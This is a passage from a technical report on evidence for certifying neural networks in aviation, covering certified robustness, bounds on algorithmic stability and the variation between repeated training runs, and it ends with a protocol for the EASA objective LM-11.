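- Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, replace sampling in the image space with a calculation on class probabilities. They report speedups of up to 494 times on two small computers, the Jetson Orin Nano and the Raspberry Pi 4.
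- *RRISE* (2026) trains a second network to estimate the result of the vote in one pass, then corrects the estimate using a separate calibration set.

The calibration in the last method makes the guarantee depend on data again. If the calibration set has no examples of wet runways at dusk, the correction may be wrong in those conditions.

### What a radius of 0.58 covers

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, each scaled from 0 to 1. A disturbance of length 0.58 spread evenly over them changes each value by 0.58/√150,528 ≈ 0.0015, or about 0.4 of one grey level (1/255), which is too small a change for an 8-bit camera to record.

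The same radius allows larger changes in fewer places, such as 148 grey levels in one value or 15 in each of 100 values. It therefore covers faint local defects, including any that an adversary could design within that distance, but not a pixel that turns from white to black, which is a distance of 1.73 in colour. Noise of two grey levels in every value has a length of 3.0, about five times the radius. The smoothed classifier will probably tolerate such noise, since its output is a vote over copies with added noise of standard deviation 64 grey levels, but only a perturbation test can confirm this. Fog, snow and most camera movements also lie far outside the radius.

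Cohen and colleagues reply that larger images remain recognisable under stronger noise, so a developer can increase both σ and the radius as the resolution increases. The radius is much more useful for functions with few inputs. If a collision-avoidance network has five inputs, each scaled from 0 to 1, a disturbance of 0.58 spread evenly across them changes each one by about a quarter of its range.

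### Certified training and monotonic networks

Certified training trains an ordinary network to be easier to verify. At each step, the training program calculates bounds on the network's outputs over a region around each example, and the loss penalises the worst output that these bounds allow. For example, if a ReLU's input ranges from −0.1 to 0.3 within the region, the verifier may have to consider negative and positive inputs separately. If training moves the range to between 0.1 and 0.5, only the positive case remains. Each ReLU settled in this way halves the number of activation patterns that the verifier may have to consider.

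Adversarial training is less useful as evidence because it uses only the damaging inputs that a search finds. It can make a network more robust without proving anything about it. But certified training can restrict a network too much. Cohen and colleagues note that in one early method, many of the weights typically became exactly zero.

A monotonic network guarantees that its output never rises, or never falls, as a chosen input increases. For example, in the remaining-useful-life estimator, more vibration would never lengthen the estimate. One way to ensure this is to feed in the negative of the vibration reading and allow only non-negative weights between that input and the output. With ReLUs, however, such a network can represent only convex functions of vibration, which are curves that only bend upward.

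A Lipschitz limit allows more varied curves. If a network $g$ can rise by at most 3 hours per unit of vibration $v$, then $g - 3v$ can never rise as $v$ increases. A network built this way could not violate the monotonicity properties in the Collins Aerospace benchmark. The engineer still has to choose the right property. Vibration changes with engine speed, so a monotonicity property may make sense only when the speed and other inputs stay the same.

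### The cost in accuracy

Smoothing and Lipschitz networks currently give the best certified results for Euclidean disturbances, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026). Hu and colleagues built LipNeXt, a Lipschitz network with up to two billion weights, and report higher certified accuracy on ImageNet than earlier Lipschitz networks. The table compares LipNeXt with the smoothing results from 2019. CIFAR-10 is a set of 32 by 32 colour images in ten classes. The third column shows the radius spread evenly over the image, assuming 224 by 224 pixels for ImageNet.

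| Method and images | Radius | Grey levels per value | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, ImageNet | 0.14 | 0.09 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LipNeXt, ImageNet | 1.0 | 0.66 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| Smoothing, ImageNet | 0.5 | 0.33 | 67% | 49% |
| Smoothing, ImageNet | 1.0 | 0.66 | 57% | 37% |
| LipNeXt, CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| LipNeXt, CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 1.9 | 92.7% | 55.8% |

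At a radius of 1, the older smoothing method is about 15 points better on both measures. The comparison somewhat favours smoothing, because its certificates are only statistical and its ImageNet figures come from 500 images. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) report further gains. Their system uses an image-generating model to remove noise from each noisy copy before classifying it, and they train the classifier to tolerate the errors this leaves.

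Unrestricted networks are still far more accurate on undisturbed images. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) uses an ImageNet classifier that is 88.6% accurate on them, almost 32 points above LipNeXt's best. Suppose this classifier fails on every image with a worst-case disturbance of length 0.14, while LipNeXt classifies 41.2% of such images correctly. LipNeXt would make fewer mistakes overall only if more than 43% of all images had such a disturbance. Camera noise almost never produces one, so judged on average accuracy alone, the unrestricted classifier is the better choice for ImageNet.

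These models lose less accuracy on easier tasks, as the CIFAR-10 results show, and recognising a runway is probably easier than telling 1,000 classes apart. The size of these networks is another difficulty. At two bytes per weight, the largest LipNeXt needs about 4 GB, eight times the memory of a current flight management computer.

### Aerospace research and possible uses

Aerospace companies have supported research in this area through DEEL, a French and Canadian programme on dependable and explainable learning. Its certification group, which included specialists from Airbus, Safran and Thales, named robustness and verifiability among seven main challenges in its white paper, *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021). The programme's Canadian partners included Bell Textron, Bombardier and CAE (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021, *How to Certify Machine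 Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*).

Three members of DEEL's core team later worked on Lipschitz networks that separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Such a network could help detect images from outside the ODD. Its score cannot change abruptly between two similar images, but the developer would still have to test whether it correctly distinguishes images inside the ODD from those outside it.

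Lipschitz limits also work for networks that label every pixel, for instance as runway or grass. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) applies them to such a network, reports that this adds little computation to training, and demonstrates the certificates in a safety-critical scenario.

For a camera function, an applicant would have to show that the restricted model still meets its accuracy requirement on ordinary images, because a certificate does not make up for missed runways. If it does, the radius can be used to check stability on each frame in flight, which offline proofs cannot do. The system could discard frames whose radius is too small and wait for the next one, as long as enough frames remain to guide the pilot. Restricted models are better suited to functions that take a few sensor readings as inputs, where the same radius covers realistic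 sensor errors and the network may lose little accuracy.

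## Mathematical stability of a learning algorithm

A stability limit for a learning algorithm bounds how much the trained model can change when the training set changes, just as a Lipschitz limit bounds how much a model's output can change when its input changes. Proving a stability limit provides evidence for LM-11 and also bounds the generalisation gap, as LM-04 requires. The known proofs work well for simple learning algorithms but poorly for those that train deep networks.

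### Uniform stability

Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, introduced the strictest common version. Let $A_S$ be the model that algorithm $A$ returns for a training set $S$ of $n$ examples, and let $S^{\setminus i}$ be the same set without its $i$-th example. If $\ell(A_S,z)$ is the model's loss on an example $z$, the algorithm has uniform stability β when

$$\big|\,\ell(A_S,z)-\ell(A_{S^{\setminus i}},z)\,\big| \le \beta$$

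for every training set, every removed example and every $z$. Replacing an example means removing one and adding another, so it changes the loss by at most 2β. Some later papers define β by replacement instead, which explains why published bounds can differ by a factor of two.

Suppose an algorithm always predicts the average of the $n$ answers in its training set, each between 0 and 1. Removing one answer moves the average by at most $1/n$, so β is at most $1/n$ if the loss is the absolute error. With the same loss, β is 1 for an algorithm that copies the answer of the most similar training example, because removing that example can change the prediction from 0 to 1 however large the training set is.

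### Why stability limits the generalisation gap

Assume that the training examples and one fresh example $z'$ are drawn independently from the same distribution. The expected error in operation is the average loss of $A_S$ on $z'$. The expected training error is the average loss of a model on a member of its own training set. Swapping $z'$ and $z_i$ does not change this average, because both come from the same distribution. The expected training error is therefore also the average loss on $z'$ of a model trained with $z'$ in place of $z_i$. The training set of this model differs from $S$ in one example, so its loss on $z'$ differs from that of $A_S$ by at most 2β. The expected training error and the expected error in operation therefore also differ by at most 2β.

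This limits only the average gap over possible training sets, but the developer has only one. The rest of the proof limits how far the gap for one training set can be from that average. Replacing one example changes the error in operation by at most 2β. It changes the training error by at most 2β + $M/n$, where $M$ is the largest possible loss, because that example also makes up $1/n$ of the average training loss. The gap therefore changes by at most $c = 4\beta + M/n$.

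The effects of $n$ independent examples mostly cancel, as random pixel noise does. McDiarmid's inequality puts a number on this: the gap exceeds its average by more than $t$ with probability at most $e^{-2t^2/(nc^2)}$. Setting this probability to δ and solving for $t$ gives the bound of Bousquet and Elisseeff. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$G \le 2\beta + (4n\beta + M)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

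The square root shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, but its coefficient contains $nβ$, so the bound is tight only if β shrinks about as fast as $1/n$.

### What the bound is worth for a kernel method

Kernel methods are the standard case in which β is known. A kernel measures how similar two inputs are, and the model's score for a new input is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training inputs. The algorithm picks the score function $f$ that minimises

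$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f,z_i) + \lambda\,\|f\|^2$$

The norm $\|f\|$ is larger for functions that vary more steeply, and the regularisation strength λ sets how heavily the algorithm penalises them. With a convex loss, this objective has a single minimum. Removing one example shifts the minimum only slightly, because each example contributes only $1/n$ of the loss. A larger λ makes the objective rise more steeply around the minimum, which reduces the shift. Bousquet and Elisseeff prove that β is at most $\sigma^2\kappa^2/(2\lambda n)$ if the loss changes by at most σ per unit of score and no input's similarity to itself exceeds κ².

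One of their examples is the support vector machine, a kernel classifier that takes its label from the sign of the score. They can't simply count errors, because the loss on one example would then be 0 or 1 and β could only be 0 or 1 too. They use a clipped loss instead, which is 1 for a score on the wrong side of zero, 0 for a score of at least 1 on the right side, and a straight line in between. With σ = κ = 1, $n$ = 100,000, $M$ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.00387, and the bound depends on λ as follows:

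| λ | β | 4nβ + M | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0005 | 201 | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | 0.00005 | 21 | 0.081 |
| 1 | 0.000005 | 3 | 0.012 |

A bound of 0.78 on the gap is almost useless because the loss can't exceed 1. The bound of 0.012 is much tighter, but the model fits the training data less well. At the minimum of the training objective, the slope of the penalty (2λ$\|f\|$) balances the slope of the loss, which is at most 1. With λ = 1, no score can therefore exceed 0.5, so every training example has a clipped loss of at least 0.5. As a result, the developer can't guarantee a true error below about 0.51.

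The middle value, λ = 0.1, is more promising. Scores can reach about 3, so the training loss can be close to zero if the two classes are well separated, and the guaranteed error would then be about 8%. Bousquet and Elisseeff also allow the developer to measure the loss with a margin smaller than 1. This lowers the training loss, but dividing the margin by ten multiplies β by ten, which weakens the guarantee again.

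Independence is a strong assumption for flight data. Successive frames from one approach look almost the same, so 100,000 frames from 1,000 landings carry much less information than 100,000 unrelated photographs. An applicant could treat each landing as one example and define its loss as the average over its frames, but $n$ would then be 1,000, and the bound for λ = 0.1 would rise from 0.081 to 0.82.

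### Sharper bounds

A developer with more data usually weakens the penalty so that the model can fit finer detail. If λ falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so does β, and the 2002 bound stops improving as the developer collects more data. This weakness comes from the second half of the proof, which treats every example as if it could shift the whole gap by 4β.

*Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Feldman and Vondrák, 2018) made the first large improvement to the bound. Their second paper, *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate* (2019), made the bound almost proportional to β. *Sharper bounds for uniformly stable algorithms* (Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy, 2019) simplified and tightened it. The proof approximates $n$ times the gap by a sum of $n$ terms, one for each training example, with an error of at most 2β$n$. Term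 $i$ is the difference between the expected loss and the loss on example $i$ for a model trained with a fresh example in place of example $i$. Each term averages to zero given all the other examples, so the terms add up almost like independent errors.

Their bound still contained a factor of log $n$, and they asked whether it was necessary. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026) give a proof of a bound without this factor in their preprint *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*. The table shows the part of each bound that depends on β, omitting constants and the confidence level. The last column uses $n$ = 100,000 and β = $1/\sqrt{n}$.

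| Bound | Dependence on β | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002 | β√n | 1 |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2018 | √β | 0.056 |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2019 | β (ln n)² | 0.42 |
| *Sharper bounds for uniformly stable algorithms*, 2019 | β ln n | 0.036 |
| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026 | β | 0.003 |

These rates describe what happens as $n$ grows, but an applicant needs a number for a specific $n$. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen give explicit constants for both their own inequality and the 2019 one. For the kernel method with λ = 0.01, their result limits the gap to 0.29 with 95% confidence, well below 0.78, while the 2019 inequality gives about 4.8, which is too large to be informative. With λ = 1, the original bound is still the smallest of the three, at 0.012 compared with 0.024 for the new one. An applicant can calculate all three and use the smallest, provided the confidence level is adjusted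 for having tried several.

The bound can't be improved much further without extra assumptions. *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2020) shows that some uniformly stable algorithms have a gap of order β + $M/\sqrt{n}$. The second term remains even if β is zero, because it comes from the random sampling of the training data. If $M = 1$, this term is about 0.003 with 100,000 examples, and reducing it to 0.0001 would take 100 million.

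*Stability and Deviation Optimal Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate $O(1/n)$* (2021) avoids this floor by bounding the excess risk, which is how much worse the trained model is than the best one available to the algorithm. Under an added condition on the losses, the excess risk can shrink as fast as (log $n$)/$n$. But a model can be close to the best available and still be too inaccurate for airborne use, so this bound would not replace evidence about the error rate.

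### Stochastic gradient descent

Developers train most networks by stochastic gradient descent, which picks one example at a time and moves the weights a short step in the direction that lowers the loss on that example. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2016) calculated β for this procedure in *Train faster, generalize better*. They assumed that the loss is convex, meaning it has no separate valleys, and smooth, meaning its slope changes gradually.

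Imagine two training runs that start from the same weights and visit the examples in the same order, with training sets that differ in one example. At most steps, both runs use the same example. On a convex, smooth loss, such a step never moves the two sets of weights further apart, provided that the steps are not too long. The runs separate only when they reach the example that differs. If the loss changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance in the weights, a step of size $\alpha_t$ adds at most $2\alpha_t K$ to the distance between them. A random draw picks that example with probability $1/n$, and the final distance changes the loss by at most $K$ times as much. Together this gives

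$$\beta \le \frac{2K^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t$$

for $T$ steps. Here β refers to replacing an example and averages over the random order of the steps.

With $K$ = 1, $n$ = 100,000 and a step size of 0.01, one pass through the data gives β = 0.02 and ten passes give 0.2. More data does not lower β if the step size and the number of passes stay the same, because the number of steps grows along with $n$. To lower β, the developer has to take smaller steps or fewer passes. A single pass with steps of $1/\sqrt{n}$ gives β = $2/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.0063. The 2002 bound fails in this range. Feldman and Vondrák obtained the first nearly optimal high-probability bounds for repeated passes on convex problems.

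The constants are still a problem. If the order of the examples is fixed, β = 0.0063 holds for every run, so the 2026 bound applies directly. It limits the gap to 1.7 with 95% confidence, which is uninformative because the loss is at most 1. Limiting the gap to 0.1 would require about 30 million examples.

Deep networks do not have convex losses, so two training runs can move apart even when they use the same example. Two nearly equal sets of weights may lie on opposite sides of a ridge in the loss, so that each step downhill takes them further from each other. If the slope changes by at most $s$ per unit of distance, a step of size $\alpha$ can multiply their separation by up to $1 + \alpha s$. With $\alpha s = 0.01$, a thousand steps can multiply it by up to about 21,000.

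Hardt and colleagues still obtained a bound by making the steps shrink as $c/t$. Apart from a constant factor, β is then at most

$$\frac{1}{n}\,T^{\,sc/(sc+1)}$$

With $n$ = 100,000 and a million steps, this is 0.01 if $sc$ = 1 but 8.7 if $sc$ = 100. The result is therefore useful only if the loss is very smooth or the steps shrink so early that the network may learn little. Penalising large weights, which is also common in deep networks, does not make the kernel result apply to them, because the penalty does not make the whole loss convex.

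### The random-label objection

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017) trained standard networks on CIFAR-10 images with random labels. The networks learned every training label but did no better than chance on new images. The same networks generalised well when trained on the correct labels.

This experiment implies a very large β. A network trained on a randomly labelled image gives that image its random label. If the developer removes the image and retrains, the new network has only a one-in-ten chance of giving the same label, since nothing in the other images predicts it. With a loss of 1 for each wrong answer, the average loss on that image rises from 0 to 0.9, so β is at least 0.9. Uniform stability has to hold for every training set, so the same β applies when the labels are correct. Uniform stability therefore cannot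 explain why the network generalises well on real data.

Bousquet and Elisseeff warned that their method could not be expected to give good bounds for algorithms that simply minimise the training error, because a stable algorithm has to accept a significant number of training errors. Deep networks often reach zero training error. Stopping training early would reduce β in the convex formula, but Zhang and colleagues found that fitting random labels took only a little longer than fitting correct ones, so a training run long enough to fit real data is almost long enough to fit random labels.

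A more promising reply is to stop requiring stability for every training set. This can make a large difference, as the nearest-neighbour method shows. It predicts by a vote among the $k$ training examples most similar to the input, and its uniform stability is very poor. But removing one of $n$ training examples changes its answer on a random new input with probability at most $k/n$, which is 0.005% for five neighbours and 100,000 examples. The runway network may plausibly behave in a similar way, because most daytime images of a runway closely resemble others in the training set, so removing one should matter little.

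Average stability gives a weaker guarantee than uniform stability, because the bound that Bousquet and Elisseeff derive from it depends on 1/δ instead of ln(1/δ). Even if removing a training example did not change the model at all, the bound for 100,000 examples would be 0.01 at 95% confidence but 2.2 at 99.9999%. The bound from uniform stability, with β = 0, is 0.008 at 99.9999% confidence.

Other researchers have looked for a notion between the two:

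- *Almost-everywhere algorithmic stability and generalization error* (2013) extends the 2002 theorem to weaker forms of stability. An algorithm that chooses between separate outcomes always has some training sets on the boundary, where one example decides the result.
- Fan and Lei (2024) obtained similarly tight bounds from a weaker, pointwise form of uniform stability, according to *Unveiling High-Probability Generalization in Decentralized SGD* (2026), a study of training without a central computer.

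All of these results assume that β is known. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen improve the results derived from β, but a developer with a deep network still has to find a small β to put into their formula. Under a weaker definition of stability, β also depends on the unknown source of the data, so the developer would have to estimate β from a finite sample or make assumptions about the source.

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) raised a different objection in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*. It applies to bounds that simultaneously limit the gap between training error and error on new data for all the models an algorithm is likely to produce. In one experiment, they trained a network to tell apart points on two concentric spheres. The network classified new random points well, but when they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to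 match, the network misclassified all the moved points. A bound that covers every likely model and data set together has to allow for such cases, so it is close to 1 even though the actual error is small.

The proof by Bousquet and Elisseeff concerns only the model the algorithm returns, so this objection does not apply to it. That is a reason to keep working on stability, but it does not reduce β for a network that fits random labels.

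### How far such a bound could satisfy LM-11

The disturbances to the training data that EASA lists for LM-11 come from its first joint report with Daedalean (2020), which describes them as possible sources of instability in the development phase. EASA expects the applicant to manage the effects of everything on its list. A proof of uniform stability covers some of these disturbances much better than others. For the kernel method with λ = 0.1 and 100,000 examples, β is 0.00005, and the results are:

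| Disturbance | What the proof gives |
|---|---|
| 100 replaced or wrongly labelled examples | Loss on any input changes by at most 0.01 |
| 1,000 such examples (1%) | Loss changes by at most 0.1 |
| Noise on every training image | Limit of 10, so no guarantee |
| Random initialisation | No effect if the solver reaches the single lowest point |
| Tuning of λ on other data | Not covered, because β assumes a fixed λ |

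The first two results are stronger than any experimental result because they hold no matter which examples are wrong. Since LM-11 requires only "an analysis", such a proof could be the main evidence for a small kernel model, together with tests for noise and tuning.

For LM-11, the applicant should limit the change in the model's output rather than in the loss. If one model places a runway corner two pixels too far left and another places it two pixels too far right, both have the same loss, but the landing system receives different positions. This takes no extra work for the kernel classifier, because Bousquet and Elisseeff prove the same limit for its score.

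For a deep runway network, no known bound of this kind would be small enough to use. A developer could apply the theory to part of the network by freezing the layers that extract features from the image and training only the last layer on separate data, with a convex loss and a penalty. The last layer is then a kernel method, and β is at most 1/(2λ$n$) if the loss and the features are scaled as above. The proof would not cover the frozen layers. If the team had to retrain them for a new camera, the features would change and the earlier result would not bound the change in the output.

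Using a loose bound only to rank candidate models would also be risky. The MLEAP report to EASA, which updates the first joint report's grid of generalisation bounds, warns that some measures based on the size of the weights correlate negatively with generalisation. A developer who chose the model with the best value of such a measure could therefore choose one that generalises worse.

Retraining cannot prove that β is small, because the definition covers every training set and every input, though one pair of training sets with very different results is enough to show that β is large. For deep networks, evidence for LM-11 therefore has to come mainly from measuring how much results vary between repeated training runs.

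## Differences between repeated training runs

To measure how stable a learning algorithm is, a team trains the network many times under slightly different conditions, runs every resulting model on the same images and compares the outputs. The comparison covers only the variations the team tried, but the method works for any network the team can train repeatedly.

### Sources of variation

Besides the disturbances that EASA lists for LM-11, training runs can differ in the order of the training data and in how the developer splits the data into training, validation and test sets, according to *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (2023). To isolate the effect of one of these differences, the developer varies it and holds everything else fixed.

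| Source | What differs between runs | How to isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | Random starting values | Change only the seed that sets them |
| Data order | Sequence of the training images | Change only the seed that shuffles them |
| Augmentation | Random crops, flips or changes in brightness | Store the altered images for the other tests, and redraw them for this one |
| Parallel hardware | Order in which a processor adds numbers | Fix every seed and allow nondeterministic arithmetic |
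| Training sample | Which landings the team happened to record | Leave out or redraw whole landings |
| Labels | Annotation mistakes | Alter labels at the measured error rate |
| Settings | Learning rate, network size and similar choices | Move each within the range that tuning explored |

Many training programs draw all their random numbers from one sequence, so a new seed changes the initial weights, the data order and the augmentation together. To vary them independently, the team needs a separate seed for each. Even then, one change can still cause another. For example, removing a landing's images from the data also changes the data order, because the later images move forward.

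### Repeatability and stability

Training is repeatable if the same data, settings and seed always give the same model. It is stable if different seeds or slightly different data give models that behave alike. A repeatable process can be very unstable, because models trained with different seeds may behave very differently even if each seed always gives the same model. Fixing the seed may therefore help with the reproducibility evidence for LM-07-SL while hiding a problem with LM-11.

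Fixing the random seed does not guarantee repeatability, because the rest of the environment must also be the same (*Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms*, 2022). A graphics processor splits a long sum among many small units and may add the partial results in whatever order they arrive. Because of rounding, the order can change the total. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0, whereas subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1.

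Such differences grow during training. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports that runs on an ordinary processor gave identical predictions once every source of randomness was fixed. On a graphics processor, the weights diverged within 100 steps and the final predictions differed significantly. In *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, Morin and Willetts (2020) found that the standard deviation of test accuracy with fixed seeds was 74% of its value with different seeds. This somewhat overstates the hardware's share, which is about 55% of the variance, because variances, rather than standard deviations, add for independent causes.

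Developers can often switch off the nondeterministic arithmetic. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, estimate that this reduces the speed of cuDNN, a widely used library, by about 15%. Changing the type of processor can also change the random numbers that a seed produces. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that five types of graphics processor gave the same numbers in requests for up to 40,960 of them, but the oldest type deviated at 40,961. The paper still reports replicating training runs between all pairs of three processor types. A developer who wants to rebuild a model years later should therefore record the processor and software versions along with the seed and the data.

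### Measures of spread

Suppose two training runs give models that each place the runway corners within tolerance on 980 of 1,000 test images:

| Condition | Images | Model A wrong | Model B wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 900 | 16 | 8 | 6 |
| Low sun | 80 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Wet runway at dusk | 20 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| All | 1,000 | 20 | 20 | 8 |

The spread of accuracy, the usual measure, is zero here. Disagreement, the share of inputs on which two models give different answers, is at least 2.4%, because exactly one model is wrong on 24 images. The models differ much more on wet runways at dusk, where model A fails on 5% of the images and model B on 50%.

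Comparing decisions alone can also miss a large change. A classifier that gives "runway" a probability of 0.51 in one run and 0.99 in another makes the same decision both times. *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (2023) treats a two-class network's output as the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. In this example, that value rises from 0.04 to 4.6. For the runway network, the natural measure is the distance between two models' predictions of the same corner. Two models that both meet a three-pixel error limit can still differ by six pixels.

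### The effect of a single bit

Summers and Dinneen trained a 14-layer network on CIFAR-10, where its accuracy averaged about 90%. Each row of the table summarises 100 runs in which only the source named in that row varied.

| What varied | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Average disagreement between two models |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% |
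| Augmentation | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| cuDNN arithmetic | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All four | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One bit of one initial weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

Each of the four sources of variation alone causes almost the full spread between runs, and so does the smallest possible change to a single weight. The measured standard deviation is 0.26 points, but it would be about 0.47 if the sources had separate effects, because their variances would add up. In one pair of runs that differed by one bit, the accuracies after three passes through the data were 41.3% and 30.9%. In linear models, a one-bit change did not alter any test predictions, as the theory of convex losses would suggest.

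An applicant who fixes all the sources of randomness but one may therefore barely reduce the differences between runs, and testing each source alone cannot show how much it contributes to the total. This pattern may not hold for every network. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, reviews earlier studies that reached opposite conclusions about whether initial weights or data order matter more. He reproduces the one-bit result but finds that it depends on how long training lasts.

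### Lucky seeds

Some of the spread in test accuracy between runs comes from the test set rather than from the models. Jordan trained a small network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times for each of four training lengths. With the longest training, average accuracy was 94.42%, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 percentage points apart. He then split the test images into two halves. The model that did best on the first half was no better than average on the second, and the top quarter of models on the first half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the second.

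A calculation explains why. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the share of runs that get image $i$ wrong. If a model's error on one image is unrelated to its errors on the others, then its test accuracy is like an average of $n$ separate coin flips, and its variance is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$$

This predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and Jordan measured 0.149. From the small excess, he estimates that true accuracy on new images from the same source varies between runs with a standard deviation of only 0.033 points.

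For a two-class problem, he derives a simpler approximation of the variance, the error rate divided by $2n$. For a runway detector with a 2% error rate and 2,000 test images, this gives a standard deviation of about 0.22 points between runs, even if all the models were equally good. The formula assumes that the runs' predictions are well calibrated as a group, so that about 30% of the images that 30% of the models label "runway" do show one.

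Real differences appear when training is unstable or when the test images come from a different source than the training images. Jordan fine-tuned the language model BERT-Large 1,000 times and estimated the real standard deviation between runs at 2.08 points, ten times that of the smaller BERT-Base. For a network trained on ImageNet photographs, the estimate rises from 0.034 points on new photographs to 0.257 on sketches. An applicant therefore cannot use a small spread on ordinary test images as evidence that the models also agree in unusual conditions.

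### Equal in testing, unequal under stress

A training process is underspecified if it can return many models that perform equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in their random seeds. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier, from the same pretrained weights. They evaluated both groups on severely corrupted images and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in varied settings. The table gives average accuracies, with standard deviations (in percentage points) in brackets.

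| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs, but the spread in their accuracy was over 20 times as large on pixelated images. Accuracy on ordinary images was also a poor predictor of accuracy on corrupted ones, so a developer could not have identified the robust models from their test scores. The spread was small on images with changed brightness, which suggests that the training data largely determined how the models responded to that change.

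In the same study, D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten models to detect eye disease in retinal photographs. On images from a type of camera absent from the training data, performance varied more between the models than on the standard test set, and by more than the smaller number of images could explain (one-sided p = 0.007). Changing the camera on an aircraft would be a similar shift. They also checked whether chance could explain why skin-disease models varied more on some skin types. It could for one of the two types that stood out (p = 0.29), but probably not for the other (p = 0.03). A team that divides its test set into many flight conditions needs the same check, because results on small groups vary more by chance.

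Overall accuracy can also hide the effects of hardware. Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues compared tools and processors on a large scale in *Randomness in Neural Network Training* and found no noticeable change in overall accuracy.

Newer studies have measured how much robustness varies between seeds, with mixed results. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that certified robustness had a standard deviation of 28.8 points and a range of 83 points across ten seeds. It compares this with an earlier study of ImageNet accuracy, in which 50 seeds had a standard deviation of 0.1 points and a range of 0.5. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026), by contrast, reports similar results across five seeds on handwritten digits. The distance from an image to a damaging input varied less with the seed than with the image.

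The choice of measure may explain part of the gap. If the required radius is 0.100 and every image has a safe distance of 0.104 in one model and 0.098 in another, the average distances differ by only 6%, but the share of images certified is 100% for the first model and zero for the second. An applicant whose safety argument depends on such a threshold can't assume that a retrained model will pass because the old one did, even if the two are almost equally accurate.

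### A protocol for LM-11

A reasonable protocol has six steps:

1. Before training, the team sets acceptance criteria based on the system requirement. They include error limits for each flight condition, a minimum level of robustness and the largest permitted difference between two models' outputs.
2. The team defines a run as the whole procedure. If it normally trains five networks and keeps the best on the validation data, one run consists of all five trainings and the choice.
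3. It repeats one run with nothing changed, to check repeatability.
4. It varies each source alone by a realistic amount.
5. It varies all the sources together and bases the main result on these runs.
6. It reports every run, including failures, and gives the spread, the worst result and the disagreement for each condition.

The team should use data separate from the final test set for this work, so that the test set stays valid.

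EASA suggests estimating bias and variance under LM-07-SL with methods such as the bootstrap, which draws a new training set of the same size from the old one, with repeats. Each new set leaves out about 37% of the original examples, a much larger disturbance than LM-11 describes. Leaving out ten landings in 1,000 is closer to what LM-11 describes. Larger removals, such as those in the crater experiment in the MLEAP report to EASA, are still informative.

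The number of runs depends on the claim. If each run is an independent draw from all the models that the training process could produce, and 95% of such models would pass, the chance that 59 runs all pass is

$$0.95^{59} \approx 0.0485$$

If all 59 runs pass, the team can say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of runs would pass, because with a lower pass rate, all 59 would pass less than 5% of the time.

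| Runs, all passing | Share of runs that would pass (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 5 | at least 55% |
| 10 | at least 74% |
| 20 | at least 86% |
| 59 | at least 95% |
| 299 | at least 99% |

To allow one failure, the team needs 93 runs for the same 95% claim. It must choose the number of runs in advance, because otherwise it could keep adding runs until the result looked good enough.

This result applies to training runs rather than flights, since a run can pass and still produce a model that fails on 2% of images. It also covers only what the team varied between runs. If all 59 runs used the same landings, the result does not extend to a training set collected at other airports.

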